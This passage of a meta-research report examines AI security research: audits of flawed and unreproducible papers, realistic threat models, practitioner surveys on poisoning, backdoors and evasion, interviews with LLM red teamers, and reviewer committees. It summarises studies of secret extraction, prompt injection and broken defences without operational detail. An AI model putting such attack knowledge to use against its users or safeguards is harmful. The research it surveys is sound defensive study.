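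Reviewers also accepted complicated systems that their authors had not compared with simple ones. KITSUNE, an intrusion detector, calculates 115 measurements for each network packet and feeds them to a group of neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious traffic and KITSUNE caught 88.2%. They don't claim that the rule would work on a real network. A simple comparison would have shown reviewers that the simulated attack was so conspicuous that almost any method could have found it.

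### Code that other people can run

Olszewski and colleagues looked for the code behind every paper that trained a machine learning model, either for security work or to study attacks. If they found code, they followed its instructions, spent up to an hour fixing problems and trained the model for up to ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

| Conference | Papers | With code | Results reproduced |
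|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 124 | 61 | 11 |
| USENIX Security | 232 | 92 | 21 |
| CCS | 236 | 96 | 19 |
| NDSS | 152 | 49 | 8 |
| Total | 744 | 298 | 59 |

More than half of the programs did not run. One printed only "DONE!", and another came with more than 70 files and no instructions. The team reproduced the results of 8% of all the papers. With more than an hour per program, they would probably have got some others to work, but few reviewers would spend even an hour.

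The papers were often too vague for others to reproduce the work from the text. In 267 of them, the authors did not give the model's settings, such as the number of layers in a neural network. About 36% of the teams collected data but did not share them, and nine in ten of those teams gave no reason.

Some conferences now have artefact evaluation committees, which run the code behind accepted papers and award badges if it works. USENIX Security introduced one in 2020 and CCS in 2023. Olszewski and colleagues compared how many authors released code before and after 2020. When they shuffled the years at random, 6.8% of the shuffles gave a larger difference than the real one, so they concluded that the committees had made no significant difference.

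That test was too weak to settle the matter. It had only three years of data after the change, and it appears to combine all four conferences, although only USENIX Security had a committee during the period. Olszewski and colleagues noticed that code the USENIX committee had checked worked more often, but authors volunteer for these checks, and those with working code have more reason to do so.

### Papers on language models

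Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers for nine kinds of mistake and found at least one in every paper. Thirty-eight of the papers were about the security or safety of language models, and the rest used the models for security work such as finding flaws in software.

The most common mistake was not specifying the exact model tested. Fifty-three papers gave too little detail throughout, and nine more did so in part. None of their authors mentioned the problem. Two teams that both tested "GPT-3.5 Turbo" may have used different versions. Evertz and colleagues tried 1,000 times to extract a secret from each of two versions, and succeeded 4.6% of the time on one and 16.1% on the other. In another test, a published method of detecting hate speech found 82% of hateful posts with one version of GPT-4 and 41% with a later one.

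Other papers used models that could not process enough text. Eight of the 15 papers on finding vulnerable code used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than 512 tokens, so the line with the flaw may be missing from the model's input.

The count for data leakage is less certain. Leakage means that a model saw the test questions or their answers during training. Evertz and colleagues found at least partial leakage in 20 papers and marked it as likely in another 27, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. To check one popular dataset of vulnerable code directly, they gave seven models the first half of each of 100 programmers' notes and 100 functions from it. None of the models completed any of them, even approximately. This suggests that some of those 27 papers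 were free of leakage, although a model may have learned from a text without being able to recite it.

The readers also agreed less often than in the earlier audits. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.55. Olszewski and colleagues scored 0.83 and regarded 0.7 as the usual minimum, and Arp and colleagues scored 0.83 on a similar scale. Judging whether a prompt was "expressive enough" is harder than checking whether a link to code works.

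None of the nine mistakes concerns whether the attacker is realistic or whether the authors tried an adaptive attack, so a team could avoid all nine and still publish a defence that fails as badly as the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke.

### Realistic attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized machine learning researchers for assuming a kind of attacker that no one had encountered in practice. They reviewed more than fifty papers on defences against small changes to an input. Nearly all used the same rules, in which the attacker is given a randomly chosen image and must keep any changes within the usual distance limit.

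Gilmer and colleagues tried to find an attacker who would have to obey those rules. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border. Spammers write their messages from scratch. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. These attackers have much more freedom than the rules allow, and Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which a change had to be unnoticeable.

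The usual example was a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. An attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over, so a car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

They also argued that an attacker may not need to alter images at all, because he can submit ordinary ones until the model makes a mistake. If a model is wrong on 5% of ordinary images, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 tries is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Many defences against small changes raised the error rate on ordinary images to some extent. If a defence raised it to 13%, the chance would be 94%, so the defence would help this attacker.

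Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry's adversarially trained digit classifier, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. They drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle, and half the time they fooled the model within six tries. People could still read the digits easily. Changing only the background instead reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

Co-author Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start this research, recorded his disagreement in the paper itself. He argued that work on small changes is useful basic research even if no one attacks that way, because it can reveal how neural networks function and where they fail. He also thought that counting ordinary errors overlooked what matters to an attacker, which is whether an error is easy to find, works repeatedly and fools many models. The fast gradient sign method finds such errors almost at once in most undefended networks.

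Small changes also make testing easier. A picture that differs invisibly from a photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so researchers can test a model on many new images without having anyone label them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant small changes as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 this had not happened, as the lines across the digits showed.

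Goodfellow's reply defends the research well, but not the reasons many authors gave for it. A team needs a plausible attacker if it claims to protect cars, though not if it wants to understand neural networks. Reviewers could have asked teams that claimed to protect cars to name such an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues similarly urged authors either to study a realistic attacker or to give a different reason for their work.

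Four years later, Apruzzese and colleagues found that research at the security conferences was also narrow. Of 1,549 papers, 88 were on adversarial machine learning (Apruzzese, 2023). Of those 88, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% were about images and 80% used standard benchmarks. They also saw an encouraging trend towards research on attackers who ignore the model and target another part of the system.

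Apruzzese and colleagues contrasted these papers with experience at companies. Researchers who study spam usually assume that one classifier reads a message and that the spammer sees its verdict at once. At a social network such as Facebook, a spammer may not learn whether, when or why the system reacted, which makes it hard to improve an attack by trial and error. Apruzzese and colleagues also examined phishing pages that had confused a security company's detector, and found no evidence of adversarial examples. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos, who has also spoken at CAMLIS, gave an economic explanation, saying that calculating an adversarial example is cheap compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern.

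But companies can only examine the attacks they notice, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept that powerful attackers may turn to these methods later. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports, from a survey of practitioners, that all the main threat models apply somewhere in industry, but that researchers often assume the attacker has too much information.

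*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the sceptical argument further, claiming that attackers of network intrusion detectors have no access to gradients, so most defences against gradient-based attacks cost more than they are worth. That may be sensible advice for a company with a small budget, but it wouldn't protect a company whose model leaks, because attackers could then compute the gradients.

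Researchers can exaggerate how well attacks work, as well as defences. Some papers report that attackers with only black-box access fool image classifiers over 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial cloud services, found them less effective, and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers also count computing time on the attacker's own machine. SaTML published this paper and the earlier one by Apruzzese and colleagues.

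### The auditors and the venues

Most of the auditors belong to the community they audited. Arp, Quiring and Christian Wressnegger worked on both the first audit and the one on language models, and Fabio Pierazzi worked on the first and on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Konrad Rieck, who also worked on the first audit, later co-chaired SaTML's programme. According to the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, the idea for the paper came shortly after a July 2022 Dagstuhl seminar that most of its authors had attended.

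Insiders know where to look for mistakes, and these insiders were willing to examine their own work. The 30 papers in the first audit include the one on DREBIN, which Arp and Rieck helped develop. But insiders may be lenient. Arp and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, and Evertz and colleagues chose not to say which papers contained which mistakes. This omission protects reputations but prevents readers from checking the verdicts. Olszewski and colleagues, who were all at the University of Florida and worked on none of the other audits, published their data with a list of the papers.

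Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the audited authors for their opinion, and 49 replied. All 49 accepted that their paper might contain at least one of the mistakes. On average they admitted to 2.8 mistakes, whereas the auditors had found at least three in every paper. Authors who resented the audit may have been less likely to reply.

None of the four teams audited AISec, CAMLIS, SaTML or a machine learning conference, so their counts can't show whether reviewers there are stricter. The nearest comparison comes from Athalye and colleagues, who retested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and got past seven. The ICLR reviewers had not noticed that the attacks used to test these defences were weak. Reviewers at the security conferences often overlooked unsuitable data and missing comparisons, which a machine learning specialist might have noticed. This suggests that each group missed problems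 in the other's area of expertise, although the security reviewers also accepted many papers with poor threat models.

Organisers have mostly responded to such problems with rules about code and data. USENIX Security set up its committee for checking artefacts before any of the audits had appeared at a conference, so the audits did not prompt it. NDSS and the Symposium on Security and Privacy still had no such committee when Olszewski and colleagues wrote in 2023. SaTML has since set deadlines for artefacts, and AISec rejects benchmark papers without a working link. These rules make results easier to check, but they don't address the most common mistakes that the first audit found. For example, a committee may reproduce a malware detector's published score without noticing that the detector has learned to recognise app stores instead of malware.

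## Surveys and interviews with practitioners

Auditors can tell from a paper whether its attacker is realistic, but not whether the people who build and defend machine learning systems have heard of such attacks or think stopping them is their job. Researchers asked practitioners about this in five studies, conducted before or just as companies began using language models widely. Interviews with people who attack language models for a living came later, and few of them cover the interviewees' training or background.

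### Whose job it is

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and their Microsoft colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing systems at each of 28 organisations. Ten of the 28 were in cybersecurity, yet only five claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did nothing to secure their models. One security analyst was far more worried about phishing and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

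Many analysts also assumed that machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow were already secure against these attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts were used to ordinary software and expected large companies to have tested what they released.

Data scientists relied on the security staff. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers hired through the freelancing site Upwork for $89 each. They did not mention security when recruiting, to avoid attracting mainly people interested in it. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. One said that computer science and cybersecurity were "completely separate fields".

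When the interviewers asked who should protect a model, participants named security programmers, the IT department, web developers and the owner of the company. A data science manager in banking had never worked on a project with the company's security team, and said the two groups lived in "two different sets of worlds".

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, asked 15 people at small European companies to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. They found most participants through start-up databases and contacted them by email or on LinkedIn. Four said that attacks on models were the concern of someone else, such as a client or another team. Seven doubted that anyone would have the ability or a reason to attack.

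Research papers had little influence on the practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study. Those who knew about attacks on machine learning had often come across them by chance, on podcasts or Reddit. A data scientist who worked on military intelligence thought that perhaps one in ten practitioners could read an academic paper. Another participant complained that authors showed off new techniques but rarely discussed whether anyone could use them. Three participants had encountered the subject in university courses, but none of them could describe a defence in detail. The security conference CAMLIS would not have reached most participants either, since they worked on tasks such as forecasting sales or transcribing calls, not on security.

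### Attacks feared and attacks met

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). They asked about the most pressing security problem in the practitioners' daily work before naming any attacks, to avoid influencing the answers. The table compares these answers with those from Kumar and colleagues, who read out a list of attacks and asked each organisation which would hurt it most.

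| Attack | Organisations that feared it most (Kumar and colleagues) | Times named as a pressing problem (Grosse and colleagues) | Incidents described (Grosse and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Model stealing (copying a model by querying it) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Backdoors | 4 | – | 0 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) | 4 | – | 0 |
| Membership inference | 3 | – | 0 |
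| Evasion | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack, but the first column adds up to 29, so at least one number is wrong. The ranking is still surprising, because evasion was by far the most popular subject among researchers. All the repeat tests of image defences and the NeurIPS contests of 2017 and 2018 used evasion attacks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that companies feared poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse within a day of its release.

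In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 people said that someone had got around their AI systems at least once, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Most of the others reported data breaches, ordinary break-ins such as strangers using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, or nothing specific. In two of the three evasion cases, self-driving vehicles had misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one poisoning case, workers hired to label training data were afraid that automation would replace them, and they stalled or sabotaged the labelling. Few papers on poisoning consider attackers like these workers, who needed neither gradients nor knowledge of the model.

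To check how carefully people answered, Grosse and colleagues also asked about an attack they had made up, in which altered training data delete the model after training. Respondents rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks, but some were highly concerned about it, so a few of the ratings for real attacks are probably guesses too. People who knew more about adversarial machine learning tended to rate the real attacks as more relevant. Learning about the attacks may have made them worry, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

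### What outsiders can reach

Practitioners' fear of attacks is a poor measure of their risk, so Grosse, Bieringer and two others next asked how much access outsiders have to AI systems. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, they surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. They asked, for example, whether outsiders could query a model or see its training data, and compared the answers with what published attacks require.

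Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, the setting in which researchers usually test defences. Black-box evasion was possible in 34.6% of cases. The number of queries allowed also differed from what researchers assumed.

| Queries an outsider may make | Respondents | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
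| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining respondents did not answer. The paper concludes that researchers mostly study numbers of queries that companies rarely allow. This is true of the individual rows but overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a model that allows 100,000 or an unlimited number. Such an attack would fit within the query limits of 24.1% of the respondents' models (the sum of the last three rows). Cutting it to 100 queries would add only 4.8 percentage points. An attack that needed just a handful of queries could add up to 15.5 more, so the paper's advice to aim for under 100 is sound.

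Researchers made more generous assumptions about attackers who poison training data. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker alters between 10% and 30% of the data. But 72% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data. An attacker could still tamper with public sources that a company collects data from, though 30% of respondents used none. Even if a company gets half of its pictures from the web, one attacker does not control half of its training data, because the pictures come from many sites.

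About 48% of respondents took a model made by somebody else and trained it further on their own data, so their models could have inherited a backdoor. Only 12 of 32 papers on backdoors examined this situation.

Respondents who knew about AI security gave outsiders about as much access as those who did not. Access may depend more on what a company sells than on what its engineers know. For example, a firm that charges for predictions has to let customers query its model.

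### Who took part

Grosse and colleagues recruited participants for the 2022 survey first among their own contacts and then by messaging members of online groups, including one for users of a software toolkit for testing attacks on models. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work. The survey therefore lacks answers from nine people who are probably typical of those the venues never reached.

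The researchers' contacts were also likely to include people who knew the research. Kathrin Grosse and Battista Biggio, who worked on both the 2022 survey and the interviews at small companies, have also helped run the field's workshops. Grosse and her co-authors report a margin of error of about 6% for the 2023 survey, but that figure is valid only for a random sample, and they recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups. They also did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, which was sensible for a study of training data but left out people who were starting to build products on other companies' language models.

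After internal risk assessments, two multinational companies refused to let Bieringer and colleagues interview their staff. Companies that have suffered an attack have the most reason to keep staff out of such studies, so the count of five incidents among 139 people may well be too low.

Small samples are a problem in newer work too. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. They report that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no difference.

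The idea is plausible and agrees with what Mink and colleagues heard, but a sample of 12 is too small to establish it. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, leaving only two for comparison. If there were no real connection, results as strong as the two for security would occur by chance 1.7% and 3.5% of the time. Because the researchers ran six statistical tests, a common rule would require each figure to be below 0.83%, but both are above it.

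### Language models and the practitioners' view

Bieringer and colleagues thought many practitioners confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security. One participant, when asked about backdoors, thought of a malicious software module instead of poisoned data. Another, discussing evasion, said the attacker would have to know which access keys the company used. Participants also tended to describe a chain of software, sometimes with several models in it, whereas researchers usually studied one model by itself.

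The practitioners' view now looks less confused. ImpNet, the compiler backdoor presented at SaTML, is as much a software problem as a machine learning one. The harm from an indirect prompt injection depends on both what the assistant is allowed to do and how its model was trained.

Research on backdoors now more closely reflects what companies do. Entrants in SaTML's Anti-BAD Challenge were in much the same position as a company that has downloaded a model from an unknown source, except that they had several tampered models to compare.

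None of the five early studies included questions about prompt injection, so they can't show how much practitioners fear it. The talk by Google employees at the 2026 Stanford conference is better evidence that practitioners have to deal with it.

### Red teamers

Companies now employ red teamers to attack language models before the public does. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it. They recruited on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked participants to suggest others. The average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Such participants are unlikely to have come to the work through years of research on image classifiers.

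Of the 17 participants in Ren and colleagues' study, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent testing firms and two worked on government projects, which leaves two unaccounted for. Some were engineers or product managers, and one was an expert in crisis management. All of them had to have dealt with harmful content produced by AI. Ren and colleagues turned away two people who attacked AI systems in textile factories, because failures there spoil cloth and do not harm users. Under the same rule, someone who had spent ten years getting malware past detectors would not count as a red teamer.

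The interviewees complained mostly about their employers. According to Ren and colleagues, resistance and inertia inside organisations made red teaming less effective, and some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after a product's release. Data scientists had similarly told Mink and colleagues that deadlines and budgets left no time or money for defences.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on 22 interviews about how people create or reuse test data and how they classify harms. The participants included one student with expertise in "AI safety and security" and another, an undergraduate in India, with expertise in "security and AI security". The field appears under this kind of description in AISec's 2026 call for papers, but not in the calls from a few years earlier.

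Kumar and colleagues found that developers and security staff knew too little about attacks on models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), citing an earlier study, reports that most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics. Such gaps matter if a chatbot's safeguards fail in some languages, as Llama's reportedly did in the CAMLIS exercise.

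*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats red teaming as a distinct kind of labour with its own risks to mental health. Red teamers may spend their days prompting a model to produce abusive content, and many have insecure jobs. The paper recommends steadier employment and a routine for stepping out of the role after each session. People who altered photographs to fool a classifier had little need for such advice. Because the paper is an argument rather than a survey, it can't show how many red teamers are affected.

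## Counts of authors, employers and reviewers

The venues may have shaped who counted as an AI security researcher through the topics they listed, the kind of contribution they accepted and the reviewers they chose. If so, the people should differ between venues in ways that fit each venue's rules. Lists of speakers and reviewers allow a partial test, since most give employers as well as names.

### 224 presentations at four meetings

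*A Panoramic View of (One Small Slice) of Cybersecurity Data Science* is John Speed Meyers's study of 224 presentations, done for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The presentations came from CAMLIS; FloCon, which has long focused on network traffic; the AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON; and AICS, a workshop on AI for cybersecurity at the academic AAAI conference. Meyers recorded the speakers' institutions and used his own judgment to classify each presentation's topics and research methods.

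He found at least 60 topics. Network traffic and malware were the leading kinds of data, and the most common combination of topic and method was training a model on labelled malware. Attacks on learning systems were also a frequent topic. Companies concerned with security dominated the list of institutions with three or more presentations, though two research centres funded by the US government also ranked high.

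AICS tended to have more speakers from universities than CAMLIS. This fits CAMLIS's rules, which let people speak based on an abstract. CAMLIS had a noticeable focus on malware, which Meyers thought might be due to the EMBER data, and it attracted researchers who built datasets.

Meyers hypothesizes that malware is a popular topic because large labelled collections of it exist and sharing them raises few privacy problems, whereas a company can't easily publish its network traffic. If he is right, speakers chose their topics partly by the data they could get.

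He says the count is neither rigorous nor comprehensive and should also have included Black Hat, RSA and the USENIX conferences. He left out NeurIPS, ICML and a leading computer vision conference because few of their presentations concern cybersecurity. A researcher who published attacks on image classifiers only at ICML in those years would therefore not appear in his data. Universities might well have ranked higher if he had included the machine learning conferences and counted attacks on models as security.

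### The committees of AISec and SaTML

The next table gives this report's own count of reviewers from the published committee lists. Each reviewer counts once, under the first employer named. BIFOLD, which is part of TU Berlin, counts as a university, while centres such as CISPA and Inria count as public research institutes. The count leaves out chairs and steering committees.

| First-named employer | AISec 2025 | AISec 2026 | SaTML 2026 |
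|---|---|---|---|
| University | 80 | 91 | 94 |
| Public research institute | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| US government-funded laboratory | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Company | 27 | 28 | 13 |
| Independent, or no employer named | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 124 | 142 | 125 |

About a fifth of AISec's reviewers work for companies, compared with a tenth of SaTML's. Microsoft has eight people on the AISec committee of 2026, up from four a year earlier. Nobody on any of the three lists gives OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer, although Katherine Lee of OpenAI gave a keynote at AISec in 2025 and Carlini, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote one of that year's papers. The two companies may not let staff spend time on reviewing, or their staff may prefer to review for larger conferences.

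Counting people by the first employer they name makes little difference here, because only one company reviewer on each list also names a university. People who have two employers but name only one are a bigger problem. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a study of 10,807 papers from three machine learning conferences, reports the same limitation. It sorts papers by their printed affiliations, so it misses company jobs that professors don't list.

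Such labels can be unstable. AISec's 2025 programme lists Chawin Sitawarin's employer as Google on one paper and the University of California, Berkeley, on another, while the committee list that year has him at Google DeepMind. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Organizing Committee* (2026) lists Nicolas Papernot with the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and Google DeepMind, in that order. The rule used here would count him only as an academic.

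### How much the committees overlap

Of SaTML's 125 reviewers in 2026, 24 were also on AISec's committee in 2025 or 2026. Twenty-two were on it in 2025 and ten in 2026, including eight who were on it in both years. (A Han Wang is on two of the three lists under different universities and may be a 25th.) SaTML's programme chair Konrad Rieck and general chair Lea Schönherr also reviewed for AISec in both years. About four in five of SaTML's reviewers were not on AISec's committee in either year.

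The chairs' own networks do seem to matter. Leaving out companies and people with no named employer, the reviewers divide by country as follows.

| Location of first-named employer | AISec 2025 | AISec 2026 | SaTML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 17 | 22 | 6 |
| United States | 23 | 21 | 40 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | 68 | 66 |

Italy supplied slightly more of AISec's reviewers in 2026 than the United States, which has far more computer scientists. Several of AISec's past editors worked at the University of Cagliari, and chairs tend to recruit people they know. Chairs may also find reviewers at invitation-only meetings such as Dagstuhl seminars. Pavel Laskov, Emil Lupu and Vera Rimmer, three of the four editors of the 2025 Dagstuhl report by Günnemann and colleagues, reviewed for AISec in 2025 or 2026.

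People could also become reviewers by volunteering. In both years the AISec organisers thanked those who had contacted them and offered to help with the reviews, but didn't say how many there were. Of the 142 reviewers in 2026, 87 had not been on the committee the year before, and some of these may have volunteered.

According to the lists, two of the 55 who stayed moved from a university to a company: Hari Venugopalan went from the University of California, Davis, to Amazon, and Gustavo Sánchez went from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology to Nemko Digital. One, Aideen Fay, moved the other way, from Microsoft to Imperial College London. One year is too short to establish a trend, but the lists show no sign of companies hiring away large numbers of the committee's academics.

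### Reviewer awards and workloads

In 2025 AISec named 56 of its 124 reviewers "Top Reviewers", including 13 of the 27 from companies (48%) and 32 of the 80 from universities (40%). The difference is too small to mean much, but it is not evidence that company reviewers are worse.

Two-thirds of the top reviewers, whose reviews the chairs had liked, returned in 2026, compared with about a quarter of the others. The chairs may have been more eager to invite the top reviewers back, or people who take reviewing seriously may be more willing to accept.

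For 2026 the chairs created several distinctions for noteworthy contributions and helpful behaviour, each shown by its own icon beside the reviewer's name. They published the code that calculates the measures behind these distinctions, which does not use a language model, and set aside 15 minutes of the programme for reviewing awards. Reviewers are unpaid, so an award they can put on a CV is one of the few rewards organisers can offer.

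Two of AISec's top reviewers in 2025, Amit Kumar Sikder and Thorsten Eisenhofer, also received *Distinguished Reviewer Awards* (2026) from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a general security conference. Reviewers with a background in attacks are useful there, since the symposium accepted Sabre in 2024 despite its impossible results. The awards don't show which papers these two reviewed.

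Reviewers for small workshops can have a light workload. According to AI-SS's *Co Chair TPC Chair Report* (2026), 30 people wrote 55 reviews of 16 submissions to that workshop on AI security, fewer than two each. Members of the NDSS 2025 committee had about 22 papers each. AISec had 142 reviewers in 2026. If it received around 156 submissions, as its earlier acceptance rate would imply, and gave each one three reviews, each reviewer would have had three or four papers. A reviewer with that many could find time to work through the formula for an adaptive attack, which someone with 22 might skip.

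### Where researchers publish on attacks and defences

Most research on attacks and defences appears outside the specialised venues. *Landseer* (2026), a paper on defences for machine learning, tallies the 54 works it draws on.

| Where the work appeared | Works |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR | 28 |
| CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS or the Symposium on Security and Privacy | 7 |
| Other conferences and journals | 15 |
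| Not formally published | 4 |

None of the 54 came from AISec, CAMLIS or SaTML. Other researchers would have made a different selection, but a venue that strongly shaped work on defences should have appeared at least once. Machine learning conferences supplied four times as many of the 54 as security conferences did, which suggests that machine learning reviewers approved most of the defences that later researchers build on.

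Papers on attacks against tabular data, such as loan applications or network traffic records, are even more scattered. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) finds 53 papers in 46 different venues. The number of papers rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off, possibly because researchers turned to generative AI. With the papers spread so thinly, few reviewers at any one venue would have seen a second paper on the subject, and many authors probably published for readers in their own application area rather than for specialists in attacks.

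Preprints far outnumber papers at the specialised venues. Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples from the preprint site arXiv, which had 13,697 entries when Waseda University (2026) took it over. A program trained on his list now scores new preprints and adds those that score at least 40%. It added 2,806 between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about 240 a month. In August 2026 it added 226, nearly six times as many as AISec accepted for the year.

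Given one paper from Carlini's list and one from outside it, the program gives the listed paper the higher score 99.8% of the time. Because it favors papers similar to those on the list, it may miss papers about a new kind of attack that use different vocabulary. The monthly totals are therefore a better measure of work on adversarial examples than of work on AI security as a whole.

### Careers that led to AI laboratories

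Carlini's career comes closest to supporting the idea that the venues turn people into AI security researchers, but employers would have had plenty of reasons to notice him without AISec. As a doctoral student of David Wagner at Berkeley, he published on adversarial examples at AISec in 2017. He also won a best student paper award at the Symposium on Security and Privacy that year and a best paper award at ICML in 2018, and he broke defences that many people were using. He then worked at Google before moving to Anthropic.

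Sitawarin was at Berkeley when he reviewed for BANDS, an ICLR workshop on backdoors, according to its *Program Committee* (2023). He was at Google DeepMind by 2025, when he reviewed for AISec and helped break twelve published defences. Ilia Shumailov, another BANDS reviewer, was at Oxford in 2023, and SaTML's 2026 committee page lists him under Google DeepMind. Edoardo Debenedetti helped run the 2024 contest on secrets in chatbots, and AISec's 2026 list gives his employers as Meta and ETH Zurich.

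Lee helped develop the language model T5 and studied how much of their training data language models memorise, then spoke at AISec as an invited expert. According to AISec, Alina Oprea spent nine years in industry at RSA Laboratories, joined Northeastern University in 2016 and won a best paper award at AISec the next year. She was general chair of the Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

These examples show that reviewers and contest organisers moved into AI laboratories, but not that the venues helped them get there. Selecting only successful careers makes any step they share look important. Measuring the venues' effect would also require counts of people with similar records who did not get such jobs, and of people in the laboratories' security teams who had no involvement with the venues.

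### Other explanations

The laboratories may have decided who counted as an AI security researcher through their hiring. Most employers would give that label to someone whose job is to attack a company's chatbot, even if a programme committee would not. The timing supports this explanation for the newest part of the field, because AISec added its topics on AI safety only in 2026, after companies had formed red teams. Hiring explains less about the years before language models, when few companies did anything to protect their models and the people who studied attacks were mostly academics.

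Open posting competes with conferences less than one might expect from the number of preprints. Many authors post a paper and submit it to a conference at the same time. A preprint can establish someone's reputation without a committee's approval, as EMBER did for two company employees. But readers can't keep up with 240 papers a month, and one obvious way to choose among them is to see which ones a good conference has accepted.

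Hacker conferences and blogs are the clearest alternative because they accept a different kind of contribution. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, mohannadcse describes reviewing 20 papers for the Symposium on Security and Privacy, of which only two were accepted. Many reported previously unknown vulnerabilities, but the committee rejected them because they read more like technical write-ups than scientific papers. A hacker audience would probably have welcomed them. One reviewer's experience is a small sample, but it is direct evidence that requiring the form of a scientific paper kept out people with real findings.

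The same findings can earn recognition elsewhere. Johann Rehberger, who is known largely for his website, had an hour for his keynote on the programme of Stanford (2026), while Milad Nasr of Anthropic had half an hour for the paper on breaking twelve defences.

Large security conferences now also cover the subject. ACM CCS's *Program Committee* (2026) lists a separate track for the security and privacy of machine learning, with its own chairs, alongside tracks for web, network and software security. An author can now send a paper on attacks to specialist reviewers at the main conference instead of to AISec. This weakens the case that the small venues are gatekeepers today, but such tracks may be those venues' most lasting effect, if they trained the people who run them.

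### People the counts miss

A list of accepted papers can look the same whether a committee welcomes outsiders or rejects nearly all of them. For example, two workshops could each accept 20 of 80 submissions, including four from companies, even if one accepted most of its company submissions and the other rejected nearly all of them.

| | Workshop A | Workshop B |
|---|---|---|
| Company papers submitted | 5 | 40 |
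| Company papers accepted | 4 (80%) | 4 (10%) |
| University papers submitted | 75 | 40 |
| University papers accepted | 16 (21%) | 16 (40%) |

Suppose practitioners at companies write 20% of the accepted papers at two workshops, A and B. At A, they submit few papers, but most are accepted, so the organisers would need to advertise more widely to raise that share. At B, they submit half of the papers and most are rejected, which could mean that reviewers are biased against them or that their papers are worse. The published programmes alone would not show which situation applied to which workshop.

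Organisers rarely publish who wrote the papers they rejected. AI-SS reports that it rejected nine papers and that authors withdrew two more, but not who wrote them. ICLR is the exception, because its archive of rejected papers is public. Someone could collect its submissions on attacks and compare acceptance rates for authors from companies, security departments and machine learning groups, though the comparison would leave out people who never submitted.
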